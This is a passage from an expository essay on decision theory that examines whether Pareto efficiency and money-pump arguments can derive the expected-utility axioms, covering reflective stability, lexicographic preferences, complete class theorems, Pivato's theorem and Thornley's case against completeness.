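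The proof has five lemmas, which use the directions an agent *forgoes*. A forgone direction is the difference between a lottery the agent could have chosen and the one it chose.

1. *An agent never forgoes a direction on one menu and the opposite direction on another.* If it did, we could build two succession problems in which the leader sees the same list but stability requires different choices.
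2. *The forgone directions form a convex set.* Take a forgone direction from each of two menus, and let a coin choose between the menus. A candidate who moves in both directions at once differs from the leader by a weighted average of the two, and the leader must reject this candidate. So the leader forgoes the average as well. By the first lemma, the average can't be zero.
3. *A single hyperplane separates the forgone directions from their opposites.* The normal vector gives each outcome a number, and every choice maximises the expected value of those numbers. There can't be two such vectors, because they would require different choices from some menu of lotteries along a line.
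4. *Ties can be broken.* Repeating the argument among the directions that lie on the hyperplane gives a ranked series of utility functions.
5. *Conversely, any agent that maximises in this way is stable.* Expected utility is linear, so a candidate who does best on every menu also does best on average.

The risk-weighted agent shows how the first lemma works. On the menu $\{X,Y\}$ it forgoes a move from $X$ towards $Y$, and on the menu $\{X/Z,Y/Z\}$ it forgoes a move in the opposite direction. In both of the following problems, a fair coin decides what the successor faces:

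| Candidate | After heads | After tails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, first candidate | $X$ from $\{X,Y\}$ | $Y/Z$ from $\{X/Z,Y/Z\}$ | $P$ |
| Problem 1, second candidate | $X$ from $\{X,Y\}$ | $X/Z$ from $\{X/Z,Y/Z\}$ | $Q$ |
| Problem 2, first candidate | A coin toss between $X$ and $Y$ | $X/Z$, the only option | $P$ |
| Problem 2, second candidate | $X$ from $\{X,Y\}$ | $X/Z$, the only option | $Q$ |

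$P$ pays 1.5 with probability 0.45, 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. $Q$ pays 1.5 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 1. In problem 1 the first candidate acts as the leader would, so stability requires $P$. In problem 2 the second candidate does, so stability requires $Q$. But the leader sees the same list in both problems and, if it is a consequentialist, must make the same choice. The risk-weighted agent values $P$ at about 1.004 and $Q$ at about 1.031, so it chooses $Q$ both times, and in problem 1 it therefore appoints a candidate who will not act as it would have.

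The first lemma also rules out an agent that prefers a coin toss to either of two different prizes. By choosing the toss, the agent forgoes a move towards each prize, and these moves are in opposite directions. So the theorem excludes the parent who wants to toss a coin for the gift, unless "by a fair toss" is part of the outcome. It also prevents anyone from explaining arbitrary behaviour with a constant utility function, because arbitrary behaviour isn't stable.

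This argument lacks the normative force of a Pareto improvement. It shows which patterns of behaviour can persist, but an agent that doesn't mind changing need not be making a mistake. An unstable leader, for example, prefers to hand over to someone who behaves differently. The essay also acknowledges that people choose successors about as rarely as they meet money pumps. It tentatively suggests that thinking may have a similar structure, because picking a plan is a bit like appointing the person who will act on it. It lists several problems with this idea, including that people can have preferences about their own thoughts and that real agents have to work out the lotteries for themselves.

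A critic in the comments argued that if an outcome includes the action that led to it, consequentialism is trivially true, and if it doesn't, the first axiom is false of people, who may want to climb a mountain for its own sake and not for any result. The essay's defence was that the theorem needs every combination of action and lottery to be possible. This excludes outcomes that mention the action, since no situation could offer "climb the mountain" as a way of not having climbed it. On this view, climbing a mountain is better treated as a result than as an action, because it takes many small movements and can fail. The defence included two concessions, that someone who insists on caring about actions as such falls outside the theorem and that theorems about behaviour alone can't fully describe human values.

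### Keeping efficiency and giving up independence

All these arguments can also be read as reasons to drop the demand for constant weights. Garrabrant's approach, geometric rationality, often replaces a weighted sum of payoffs with a geometric average. When the weights are equal, this means maximising the product, as in Nash bargaining. The choice from any one menu is still Pareto efficient, but independence fails. On the first of the two menus, $(4,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both have a product of zero, while tossing a fair coin between them gives $(2,0.5)$, with a product of 1. Independence rules out preferring a toss between two equally good options to both of them.

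The case for the product is clearest when the two payoffs belong to different people. With equal weights, maximizing the sum gives everything on menu 1 to the first person. That may be a fair bargain if they agreed to it before the coin picked the menu, since each could expect 2. Without that agreement, the second person has little reason to accept it, and maximizing the product gives them something. Similarly, a couple who want to live in different cities may prefer tossing a coin to letting either of them decide. Geometric rationality treats that preference as reasonable in itself, instead of counting fairness as part of the outcome.

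Garrabrant's other reason is that updateless agents still care about worlds that their observations have ruled out. Demski set out to derive independence from Pareto efficiency, but has since explored a theory without independence. His "Geometric UDT" (November 2025) combines Nash bargaining with updateless decision theory.

In the two-menu problem, an agent that chose a plan in advance to maximise the product of its average payoffs would choose $(2,2)$ if the coin were fair, so the argument against the menu-by-menu bargainer wouldn't apply to it. But its weights would still change with the probabilities of the menus. If menu 1 came up 90% of the time, it would choose a plan that averages $(2.6, 0.65)$, which only the weights 0.2 and 0.8 support. If menu 1 came up 10% of the time, the weights would have to be 0.8 and 0.2.

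## Why continuity does not follow from admissibility

Continuity rules out treating one thing as infinitely more important than another. But an agent can violate continuity without ever choosing a dominated option, so admissibility doesn't imply continuity.

### An agent that breaks ties

A farmer might rank options by how many apples they yield if the field is normal, and look at the strange case only to break ties. This is a *lexicographic preference*, named after the way dictionaries order words, using the second letter only when the first letters match. The farmer prefers planting apples, which yields $(10,0)$, to planting carrots, which yields $(0,5)$, and prefers planting carrots to doing nothing, which yields $(0,0)$.

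The farmer can mix the best of these options with the worst by planting apples with probability $p$ and doing nothing otherwise. The expected yield is $(10p,0)$, which the farmer prefers to carrots for any $p$ above zero. When $p$ is one in a million, the farmer gives up five apples in the strange case for an expected gain of 0.00001 of an apple in the normal one. These preferences violate continuity, which requires some mixture with $p$ above zero to be worse than carrots.

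The farmer never picks a dominated option. The same is true of any agent that ranks options by their weighted sum of utilities across states, breaks ties with a second set of weights, and so on, provided that no weight is negative and every state has a positive weight in at least one set. Suppose option $v$ dominates option $v^*$, so that $v$ is at least as good in every state and better in some state. Then $v$ has at least as high a weighted sum under every set of weights, and a higher one under any set that gives positive weight to a state where $v$ is better. At least one set does, so the agent ranks $v$ above $v^*$.

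1. $v$ is at least as good in every state, so its weighted sum is at least as high under every set of weights.
2. $v$ is strictly better in some state, and some set gives that state a positive weight. Under that set, $v$ has the higher sum.
3. So there is a first set under which the two sums differ, and it favours $v$.
4. The agent therefore ranks $v$ above $v^*$ and doesn't choose $v^*$ when $v$ is available.

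This agent also satisfies the other three axioms. It can compare any two options, its ranking is transitive, and mixing two options with the same third one shrinks the differences between them without changing their order. Admissibility therefore doesn't imply continuity, even when combined with completeness, transitivity and independence.

The farmer violates continuity when comparing results across states. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom is about lotteries with known chances, and a similar agent violates that too. Suppose an agent ranks lotteries by the chance of survival and breaks ties by expected money. If one option's outcome is at least as good as another's in every state and better in some state with positive probability, then it either raises the chance of survival or leaves that chance the same and raises expected money. So this agent never picks a dominated option either, although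 it won't accept any risk of death for an extra dollar. (The reflective stability theorem also leaves room for such agents, since it ends in a ranked series of utility functions.)

### Always forecasting zero

The same problem affects the complete class theorem. In the first version of *Complete Class*, Demski stated that a policy is admissible if and only if it is optimal under a *non-dogmatic* prior, one that gives every world-state positive probability. A commenter gave a counterexample about forecasting.

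An agent must report a probability $p$ that a coin will land heads. The agent loses $(1-p)^2$ if the coin lands heads and $p^2$ if it lands tails. Forecasting 0 is admissible because it loses nothing if the coin lands tails, while every other forecast loses something. No randomised forecast dominates it either, since any chance of a positive forecast means an expected loss under tails.

If the agent gives heads a probability of $q$, its expected loss is

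$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2,$$

which is smallest at $p=q$. Forecasting 0 is therefore optimal only if $q$ is exactly 0. Suppose the agent thinks heads has a 1% chance. Raising the forecast from 0 to 0.01 costs 0.0001 if the coin lands tails and saves 0.0199 if it lands heads, for an expected saving of 0.0001. However unlikely heads is, some small increase in the forecast is worthwhile.

The commenter also asked whether the hyperplane in the proof could be parallel to one of the axes, as it is here, and Demski agreed that it could. The separation theorem guarantees only that no achievable option has a higher weighted sum than the chosen one, but the original proof had assumed a strict inequality. Demski corrected the essay, which now states that a policy is admissible if and only if it is optimal under some prior, with zero probabilities allowed. Demski suspected that the original version might still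 hold with finitely many actions but had no proof at the time. It does hold when everything is finite, by the argument from a closed cone of directions.

### Curved frontiers

Zero weights are sometimes unavoidable. Suppose the achievable payoffs in two states form a quarter disc, the set of points with non-negative coordinates within distance 1 of the origin. The admissible options are the points on the arc from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$. Maximizing the weighted sum of payoffs gives $(0.8,0.6)$ when the weights are in the ratio 4 to 3, and a point close to $(0.99995,\,0.01)$ when the ratio is 100 to 1. As the second weight shrinks, the best point moves towards $(1,0)$, but it reaches $(1,0)$ only when that weight is zero.

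This is because the arc is vertical at $(1,0)$. A short move along it from there loses 0.005 in state 1 and gains about 0.1 in state 2, or 20 units gained for each unit lost. A move a tenth as long gains 200 for each unit lost. So any positive weight on state 2, however small, makes a short enough move worthwhile.

We now place the quarter disc on top of a square with sides of length 1. The right-hand edge of the new shape runs straight up from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$ and then curves to $(0,2)$. Every point on the straight part gives the maximum of 1 in state 1, but only the top one, $(1,1)$, is admissible.

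| Menu | Option | Admissible? | Weights that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter disc | (0.8, 0.6) | Yes | 4/7 and 3/7 |
| Quarter disc | (1, 0) | Yes | 1 and 0 |
| Quarter disc on a square | (1, 1) | Yes | 1 and 0 |
| Quarter disc on a square | (1, 0.5) | No | 1 and 0 |

One direction of Demski's corrected theorem is still too strong, because $(1,0.5)$ in the last row is optimal under a prior but dominated. The bottom two options have the same supporting weights, so only a tie-break can separate them. An agent that maximises its payoff in state 1 and breaks ties by its payoff in state 2 picks $(1,1)$.

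In the comments on *Complete Class*, cousin_it described a milder case, in which the frontier changes smoothly from a flat stretch to a curve. If the flat stretch slopes downwards, all its points are admissible and the same positive weights support them all. A rule such as "maximise $U+V$, and break ties by maximising $U$" then selects one end of the stretch. The tie-break here only chooses among admissible options, whereas in the table it also excludes dominated ones.

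With two states, the second set of weights can ignore the first state, but this doesn't always work with three or more. Che and colleagues give an example in which $(0.5,0.5,-0.5)$ is admissible, but the first set of weights must be equal on states 1 and 2 and zero on state 3. The options that tie under these weights include points of the form $(t,\,1-t,\,-t)$, and the original option is the one with $t=0.5$. If state 3 alone broke the tie, the agent would choose a lower $t$ and reject the original option. Weights in the ratio 2 to 1 to 1 avoid this, since they give all these points the same score. So the second set of weights has to count the first two states again.

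### When positive weights are enough

Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved in 1953 that we can approximate every admissible option as closely as we like with options that are optimal under all-positive weights. On the quarter disc, the points that are optimal under the weights $(1,1/n)$ approach $(1,0)$ as $n$ grows.

With two states, a limit of options that are each optimal under positive weights is always admissible, but with three states it may not be. Che and colleagues adapt an example in which the achievable set contains an arc of points $(\sin\theta,\cos\theta,0)$ starting at $(0,1,0)$, together with the point $(0,1,1)$ and all mixtures. The weights $(0.6,0.8,0.1)$ give $(0.6,0.8,0)$ a score of 1 and $(0,1,1)$ a score of 0.9. Closer to the start of the arc, the weights $(0.28,0.96,0.02)$ give $(0.28,0.96,0)$ a score of 1 and $(0,1,1)$ a score of 0.98. Points like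 these are admissible because each is optimal under positive weights, but they approach $(0,1,0)$, which is inadmissible because $(0,1,1)$ dominates it.

These difficulties disappear if the achievable set has finitely many corners. If we replace the arc of the quarter disc with straight lines between $(0,1)$, $(0.6,0.8)$, $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(1,0)$, the best exchange available from $(1,0)$ gives up 0.2 in state 1 for 0.6 in state 2, or three units gained for each unit given up. Any weights that favour state 1 by more than three to one, such as 0.8 and 0.2, therefore support $(1,0)$. Adding corners on the arc nearer to $(1,0)$ raises the required ratio, and on the full arc no finite ratio is enough.

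The forecaster's problem disappears in the same way if the forecaster may report only whole percentages. The smallest increase from 0 is then to 1%, which raises the loss by 0.0001 under tails and lowers it by 0.0199 under heads. So forecasting 0 is optimal under any prior that gives heads a probability of at most 0.5%.

Che and colleagues also give a short general proof. A set with finitely many corners has finitely many faces (such as corners, edges and sides). The options that are optimal under all-positive weights form a union of some of these faces, including their boundaries, so a sequence of such options can't converge to a point outside that union. By Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell's theorem, every admissible option is the limit of such a sequence, so it is also optimal under all-positive weights.

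An efficient option is *proper* if there is a limit to how much an agent could gain in one state per unit lost in others. The same limitation arises when the coordinates are people rather than states. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) studies groups that only approximately respect their members' preferences, and finds that a simple approximate version of the Pareto condition does not guarantee every member a positive weight.

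### Ranked lists and infinitesimal weights

Wald and Wolfowitz (1951) used ranked lists of weights to characterize admissibility in statistical problems with finitely many states and decisions. They proved that a policy is admissible if and only if it is optimal under a first prior, then under a second among the policies that tie, and so on, with every state getting a positive probability somewhere in the list. Statisticians call such policies *stepwise Bayes*. The theorem allows observations to take infinitely many values, so it covers problems where the achievable set is curved. *A Minimal Complete Class Theorem for Decision Problems* (Li and Meeden, 1994) uses stepwise Bayes policies for problems with finitely many states.

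Che and colleagues proved that the same holds for any closed and convex set of payoffs with $n$ coordinates, and that $n$ sets of weights are always enough. The short proof above covers one direction. The harder direction, from an admissible option to a list, goes roughly like this:

1. Add to the achievable set every point that is worse than something in it. This doesn't change which points are admissible. It does ensure that no supporting hyperplane has a negative weight, because otherwise the agent could raise the weighted sum without limit by throwing away utility.
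2. The admissible option lies inside some face of this larger set. A theorem of convex geometry allows us to reach any face in stages, maximising one weighted sum and then another among the points that remain.
3. The later sums may have some negative weights. All the remaining points tie under the previous set of weights, so we can add a large multiple of that set to make these weights positive without changing the comparison.
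4. Each stage lowers the dimension of what remains, so the process ends after at most $n$ stages. If some state still had no weight, the final face would contain points that differ only by a loss in that state, and some of them would be dominated. But all points in the face of an admissible option are admissible.

Che, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima*, work out what this does to the continuity axiom. They consider complete and transitive rankings of payoff vectors that respect dominance and don't change when we add the same vector to both sides of a comparison or multiply both by the same positive number. The form of the weights then depends on how much continuity we add:

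| Continuity requirement | Form of the weights |
|---|---|
| Small changes in any or all states never reverse a strict preference | One set of positive real numbers |
| For each strict preference, there is at least one state in which small changes don't reverse it | A ranked list in which each set covers more states than the one before |
| None | Positive numbers that may include infinitesimals |

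The farmer who puts the normal field first meets the second requirement. The preference for $(0,5)$ over $(0,0)$ survives a small change in the strange case, although not in the normal one. An agent that weights both states equally and breaks ties in favour of state 2 doesn't meet it. It prefers $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, but the slightest reduction in either payoff of $(0,1)$ reverses the preference. *“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* shows that we never need rankings of this last kind to explain why a single option is admissible.

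An *infinitesimal* is a positive number smaller than $1/n$ for every positive whole number $n$. The real numbers contain no infinitesimals, but a larger system, the hyperreal numbers, does. If $\varepsilon$ is infinitesimal, the weights $(1,\varepsilon)$ rank options as the farmer does. The strange field has positive weight, so $(1,1)$ beats $(1,0)$, but no gain there can outweigh a real loss in the normal field.

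Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, extend this idea to statistical problems with infinitely many states. Wald's theorems needed strong assumptions about such problems, but Duanmu and colleagues assume little more than that policies can be mixed. They prove that a policy is admissible if and only if it is optimal under a prior that gives every state at least an infinitesimal probability. They start from the finite theorem with all-positive weights, and show that finitely many states are enough to establish that a policy is admissible compared with any finite set of rivals and their mixtures. They then use hyperreal analysis to extend the result to infinitely many rivals and states.

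Suppose heads has probability $q$. If the forecaster who always reports 0 switched to reporting $p$, the expected loss would fall by $2qp-p^2$. When $q$ is infinitesimal, this is negative for every positive real $p$, so 0 is the best real forecast. The infinitesimal forecast $q$ would do slightly better, but the theorem compares the policy only with policies that forecast real numbers.

Other theorists dropped the continuity axiom directly. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner kept the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and showed that a ranked list of utility functions can then represent preferences between lotteries. The agent that puts survival before money has a list of two. In 1991 the economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel did something similar for choices without known odds. They represented preferences with a single utility function and a ranked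 list of probability distributions, called a *lexicographic probability system*. The farmer's preferences can be represented this way.

In *Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability*, De Bock and de Cooman (2019) also treat a condition like continuity as optional. Their basic axioms for coherent choice don't include it, and when they add further properties, the representations they obtain include lexicographic probability systems.

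### Pivato's theorem

Demski doesn't try to derive continuity, and instead relies on the theorem from Pivato that gives utilities, some of them possibly infinite, without it.

The theorem is about options that assign an outcome to each of infinitely many states. The agent must have complete and transitive preferences between options that differ in only finitely many states. These preferences must also be separable, which the argument from coin flips assumed but did not derive. Finally, swapping the outcomes of any two states must not change how good an option is.

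Pivato's Theorem 2 is that an agent meets these conditions if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that option $x$ is at least as good as option $y$ exactly when

$$\sum_i \big[u(x_i)-u(y_i)\big]\ \ge\ 0.$$

The values of $u$ belong to a *linearly ordered abelian group*, a collection of things we can add, subtract and rank, where adding the same thing to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the result. The real numbers are one example, but the values can also be pairs of numbers, ranked by the first number with ties broken by the second.

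The sum comes from counting states. Suppose one option yields ten apples in two states and none in a third, another yields five in all three, and they agree everywhere else. Swapping states makes no difference, so only the number of states with each outcome matters. Preferences are separable, so we can ignore the states where the options agree. If the agent is indifferent between the options, two tens and a zero have the same total utility as three fives. Setting $u(0)=0$ and $u(10)=1$ then gives $u(5)=2/3$.

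We can also combine comparisons by placing them in separate states, and two improvements combined this way are still an improvement. This is why there must be infinitely many states. Combining comparisons gives the differences in value the structure of an ordered group, without using lotteries or real numbers.

Each of these groups fits inside a space of possibly infinite lists of real numbers, ranked lexicographically (Hahn's theorem). Such a group fits inside the real numbers exactly when it is *Archimedean*, meaning that enough copies of any positive amount add up to at least as much as any other amount (Hölder's theorem).

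For preferences, the Archimedean condition means that any improvement, repeated in enough separate states, makes up for any loss. An agent that puts survival before money violates this, because no number of states with an extra dollar makes up for one state in which it dies. If the condition holds, the utilities are real numbers. Demski remarks that readers who dislike infinite utilities can assume they never occur, but that amounts to assuming the Archimedean condition, which serves as the continuity assumption here.

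Without the condition, very different agents count as maximising a sum. Pivato's example is *leximin*, a rule that compares options by their payoffs in the worst state, then the second worst if those are tied, and so on. Let $u(r)$ be a list with one position for every possible payoff, with $-1$ in position $r$ and 0 elsewhere. Adding these lists over the states gives, in each position, minus the number of states with that payoff. Leximin ranks two options by the lowest payoff at which their totals differ, preferring the option with fewer states there.

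The options $(1,3,9)$ and $(1,2,50)$ each have one state with a payoff of 1. Only the second has a state with a payoff of 2, so the first is better, as leximin requires. The agent gives up 41 units in the third state to avoid losing one in the second, and is still maximising a sum of utilities.

This sum differs from the weighted sums in the complete class theorem, which use numerical payoffs fixed in advance. Leximin prefers $(2,2)$ to $(1,10)$. If we add 10 to both payoffs in state 1, the options become $(12,2)$ and $(11,10)$, and leximin prefers the second. An agent with fixed weights on those payoffs could not reverse its preference this way.

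Free swapping also means that the agent treats all the states as equally likely, since it never matters which state has which outcome. Pivato compares the condition to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, the rule of giving equal probabilities to possibilities we have no reason to distinguish. Equal likelihood is reasonable for states that differ only in how some fair coins land, but not for normal and strange fields in general. The theorem therefore provides utilities but no prior, so Demski still needs admissibility to provide the weights.

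Theorem 2 also applies only to options that differ in finitely many states. If a world-state records an endless series of coin flips, "heads on the first flip" includes infinitely many states, so the theorem doesn't apply to a choice between $X/Z$ and $Y/Z$. Pivato has a second theorem for such choices, but it assumes a weak form of continuity. Demski's sketch doesn't cover this.

### Almost a money pump

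For continuity, unlike the other three axioms, Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* offers only an argument that is almost a money pump.

No finite series of known offers can be a complete money pump against the farmer. The farmer's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, so the farmer can work backwards from the last choice to find a plan they rank at least as high as any other. The proof at the start of this section shows that no available plan dominates it.

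A trader can still get the farmer to accept a nearly certain loss. Suppose the farmer is about to plant carrots, and the trader offers instead a lottery with a one-in-a-billion chance of planting apples and otherwise nothing. The farmer accepts, and almost certainly ends up with an empty field. But an agent that satisfies continuity would accept the same lottery if it valued the prize enough, so accepting a nearly certain loss isn't irrational in itself. The farmer differs only in accepting at every positive probability.

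The money pumps for the other axioms themselves rely on a weak continuity assumption, that an agent would accept some small loss in exchange for anything it prefers. Gustafsson calls this *Unidimensional Continuity of Preference*. The loss can be in money or in anything else the agent cares about.

Even a small fee can reverse the farmer's preference. Suppose $X$ yields $(5,5)$ and $Y$ yields $(5,4)$, so the farmer prefers $X$, but only by a tie-break. If the trader charges 0.01 of an apple in both states for $X$, it yields $(4.99,4.99)$, and the farmer prefers $Y$. Any smaller fee in apples has the same effect. The trader would need to charge something else that doesn't affect the farmer's first priority.

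### Whether the gap matters in practice

No finite series of choices from finite menus can reveal that an agent violates continuity. Suppose the farmer faces a thousand menus, each offering $(1,0)$ or $(0,n)$, with $n$ running from 1 to 1,000. The farmer always takes $(1,0)$, but so would an agent with ordinary weights in the ratio 1,001 to 1. In general, if an agent has ranked sets of weights $w^1,w^2,w^3,\dots$, then the single set

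$$w^1+\varepsilon w^2+\varepsilon^2 w^3+\cdots$$

supports all its choices from any finite number of such menus, as long as $\varepsilon$ is a small enough positive real number. Only an unlimited range of menus forces $\varepsilon$ to be infinitesimal. Someone who wants to predict a limited number of choices can therefore assume continuity at no cost.

Continuity also rules out very little by itself. The farmer's near-total disregard for the strange field seems unreasonable, but an agent with weights of a trillion to one satisfies continuity and makes the same choice as the farmer in almost any realistic case. If the farmer has good reason to think the field may well be strange, the mistake is ignoring that reason, and satisfying continuity wouldn't correct that mistake.

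The usual argument for giving up continuity is that some things seem too important to trade. *A Savage-like axiomatization for nonstandard expected utility* (Molnar, 2017) gives the example of someone who accepts Savage's other axioms but refuses to bet their life against a penny at any finite odds. This preference is hard to live by because nearly everything we do slightly changes the risk of death, including driving across town to save a few dollars. An agent that always put survival first would almost never find two options with exactly the same risk, so money would almost never affect its choices. Most people's behaviour fits a very high but finite value on survival better than an infinite one.

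A better use of infinitesimals is to handle events of probability zero. In Molnar's example, a friend offers you a bet in which you pay \$1,000 if a die lands on its edge, and otherwise nothing happens. If you give that event a probability of zero, accepting and refusing both have an expected value of zero, so you are indifferent between them even though refusing dominates accepting.

We can sensibly give a real die a small positive probability of landing on an edge, but we can't do the same for every event if there are too many states. If a dart could land on any point of a board and probabilities are real numbers, all but countably many points must have probability zero. An agent that maximises expected utility with such a prior can be indifferent to a loss at one of those points. To be sure of never accepting a dominated option, it needs a tie-break or infinitesimal probabilities, so Pareto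 efficiency is a reason to give up continuity in this case.

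## Whether completeness can be derived or must be assumed

An agent can follow the rule "never pass up a Pareto improvement" only if it can tell when one outcome is at least as good as another. The complete class theorem assumes that it always can. The completeness axiom guarantees this, so an argument from Pareto efficiency must either derive completeness or assume it.

### How a gap differs from indifference

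Someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may be *indifferent*, which means that each is at least as good as the other, or may have a *preferential gap*, which means that neither is at least as good as the other. Completeness rules out preferential gaps but allows indifference.

Thornley distinguishes indifference from a gap by making one option slightly better or worse. If you are indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, adding a bill to one will make you prefer that pot, and removing a bill from it will make you prefer the other. A gap can survive such changes. For example, adding a dollar to the egg might not make you prefer it to the album. Adding a million dollars might, but it doesn't have to.

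No utility function can represent a gap like this. Call the egg $A$, the egg with the dollar $A^+$, and the album $B$. If having no preference meant assigning equal utilities, $A$ and $B$ would have the same utility, and so would $B$ and $A^+$. Then $A$ and $A^+$ would also have the same utility, but you prefer $A^+$ to $A$.

Completeness doesn't follow from the fact that an agent always has to choose something. An agent with a gap in its preferences can pick arbitrarily, so a single choice doesn't reveal whether it has one, though a pattern of choices can. For example, an agent that sometimes takes the album over $A^+$ and sometimes takes $A$ over the album, but always takes $A^+$ over $A$, is not choosing by any fixed utility function.

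Many theorists doubt that rationality requires complete preferences. Lederman cites the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory and found it hard to accept even as an ideal.

### What the cited theorems assume

Thornley's essay is about a claim that often appears in writing on AI safety, that theorems show any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility to be liable to choose dominated strategies. Thornley went through the results that people cite for this and found that none of them states it:

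| Result | What it establishes | Does it concern losses? |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences between lotteries fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms | No |
| Savage | A similar result that also derives the probabilities | No |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | A similar result for Jeffrey's version of decision theory | No |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | No |
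| Dutch book arguments | Someone can sell an agent bets that lose for certain if its beliefs break the rules of probability | Yes, but they restrict only beliefs |
| Complete class theorem | An undominated policy is optimal under some prior | Yes, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Thornley traces the claim to a 2007 paper in which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro tried to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and so treated any ranking without cycles as a full ranking.

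The complete class theorem, the most important theorem here, needs completeness at the start of its proof. Without completeness, no single utility function gives each outcome a number, so a policy has no payoff vector. The proof then has no points to separate with a hyperplane, and so no normal vector to supply the weights.

The other derivations also assume completeness. Mongin and Pivato's theorem about rows and columns starts from complete preferences, as does Pivato's theorem about infinite utilities. Border counts every choice as a strict preference, which leaves no room for arbitrary picking. Gustafsson, in arguing for the version of independence that expected utility theory needs, uses completeness to exclude an agent with a preferential gap between $X/Z$ and $Y/Z$.

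### The money pump for completeness

We could still derive completeness by showing that gaps lead to losses, and the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a way to do this in 1997. Suppose an agent prefers $A$ to a slightly worse version, $A^-$, and has a gap between $B$ and each of them.

1. The agent has $A$ and can swap it for $B$. It doesn't prefer $A$, so it might swap.
2. It can then swap $B$ for $A^-$. It doesn't prefer $B$, so it might swap again.

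The agent then has $A^-$ when it could have kept $A$. For example, it might trade an egg and a dollar for an album, and then trade the album for the egg alone.

But the agent's preferences don't require it to take both swaps. Thornley therefore proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. Once it has given up $A$, the agent can't take $A^-$, so it keeps $B$.

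This defence would be poor if the policy sometimes made the agent act against its own preferences, but Thornley proves that it never does, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what offers are coming, and that it can work backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent has turned down $A$ to reach a choice between $B$ and $C$.

1. The agent foresaw this choice, so it wouldn't have turned down $A$ if both $B$ and $C$ were worse than $A$.
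2. Suppose the policy now makes it take $C$ although it prefers $B$. Then the policy must forbid $B$.
3. The policy forbids $B$ only if the agent prefers $A$ to $B$.
4. The agent prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, so by transitivity it prefers $A$ to $C$.
5. Both $B$ and $C$ are then worse than $A$, which contradicts step 1.

The reasoning extends to larger trees. It fails if the agent is wrong about which options it will face later, because the agent might give up $A$ in the hope of $A^+$ and then find that its only options are $A^-$ and something even worse. An agent with complete preferences can make the same mistake, so Thornley attributes the failure to the mistaken belief and not to the preferences.

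A commenter found a case that the original policy handles badly. Suppose you turn down \$10 for a gamble that is very likely to pay \$100, but it pays nothing. If someone then offers you \$9, you should take it, but the policy forbids this because \$9 is worse than the \$10 you turned down. Thornley agreed and restricted the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

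### Why it matters whether the agent looks back

In Gustafsson's stronger version of the money pump, the agent's preferences do force it into a loss. The argument assumes that agents must be forward-looking, so taking $A^-$ over $B$ can't be irrational, even though $A$ used to be available. But ending up with $A^-$ is irrational, and Gustafsson holds that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, so the mistake must be giving up $A$. This yields a general rule against moving from $A$ to a choice between $B$ and $A^-$, which Gustafsson uses to build the forcing money pump.

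Thornley rejects the assumption that only options still reachable matter, because the policy depends on what the agent has turned down. A commenter also objected to the rule itself. Suppose you have a preferential gap between apples and bananas, meaning that you neither prefer one to the other nor are indifferent between them. The rule makes you prefer a banana to a choice between an apple and a slightly worse banana, in case you choose the worse banana. That would make sense as a way to break a tie, but a tie requires indifference.

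Hammond's premises about decision trees rule out gaps for a similar reason. Suppose a behaviour rule accepts both options from $\{A,B\}$ and both from $\{A^-,B\}$, but only $A$ from $\{A,A^-\}$. Compare three trees that all lead to $A$, $A^-$ or $B$:

- The agent takes $A$ or goes on to choose between $A^-$ and $B$. If the rule allows it to go on, both $A^-$ and $B$ are acceptable results, and otherwise neither is.
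- The agent takes $A^-$ or goes on to choose between $A$ and $B$. Here $A$ and $B$ are either both acceptable or both unacceptable.
- The agent takes $B$ or goes on to choose between $A$ and $A^-$. Here $A^-$ is never an acceptable result.

If the shape of the tree doesn't matter, the acceptable results must be the same in all three trees. $A^-$ is unacceptable, so $B$ is too, and therefore so is $A$, which leaves the agent with no acceptable result.

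So completeness, like independence, follows if agents must be forward-looking. But looking back requires less of an agent here than it did for independence. A resolute risk-weighted agent has to take $Y$ after heads, even though a forward-looking version of it would prefer $X$. An agent that follows Thornley's policy only has to take a particular option when it has no preference between the options.

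### Replies to Thornley

Several commenters objected to the title *There are no coherence theorems*, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about coherence in an ordinary sense. Thornley was happy for people to use the term more loosely, but pointed out that the theorems it would then include don't show that agents who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies.

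One commenter asked for an example of a powerful agent that is neither dominated nor describable as a maximiser, and suggested that Thornley's reasoning would also apply to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. Thornley replied that we can describe a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. The agent with $A$, $A^-$ and $B$ is different because it prefers $A$ to $A^-$. The commenter added that an agent can also be dominated by failing to pick up free money. But an agent with a preferential gap between an apple and a banana can still trade the apple for a banana and \$10,000.

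A more serious objection is that an agent following the policy gradually comes to behave as if its preferences were complete. Once it has chosen $A$ over $B$, it can't later choose $B^-$ over $A$, so to an observer it seems to prefer $A$ to $B^-$. Thornley accepts this, and agrees that enough past decisions could settle all the agent's later choices. But the agent can still choose either $A$ or $B^+$, for example, and settling every such case may take a very long time, if it ever happens.

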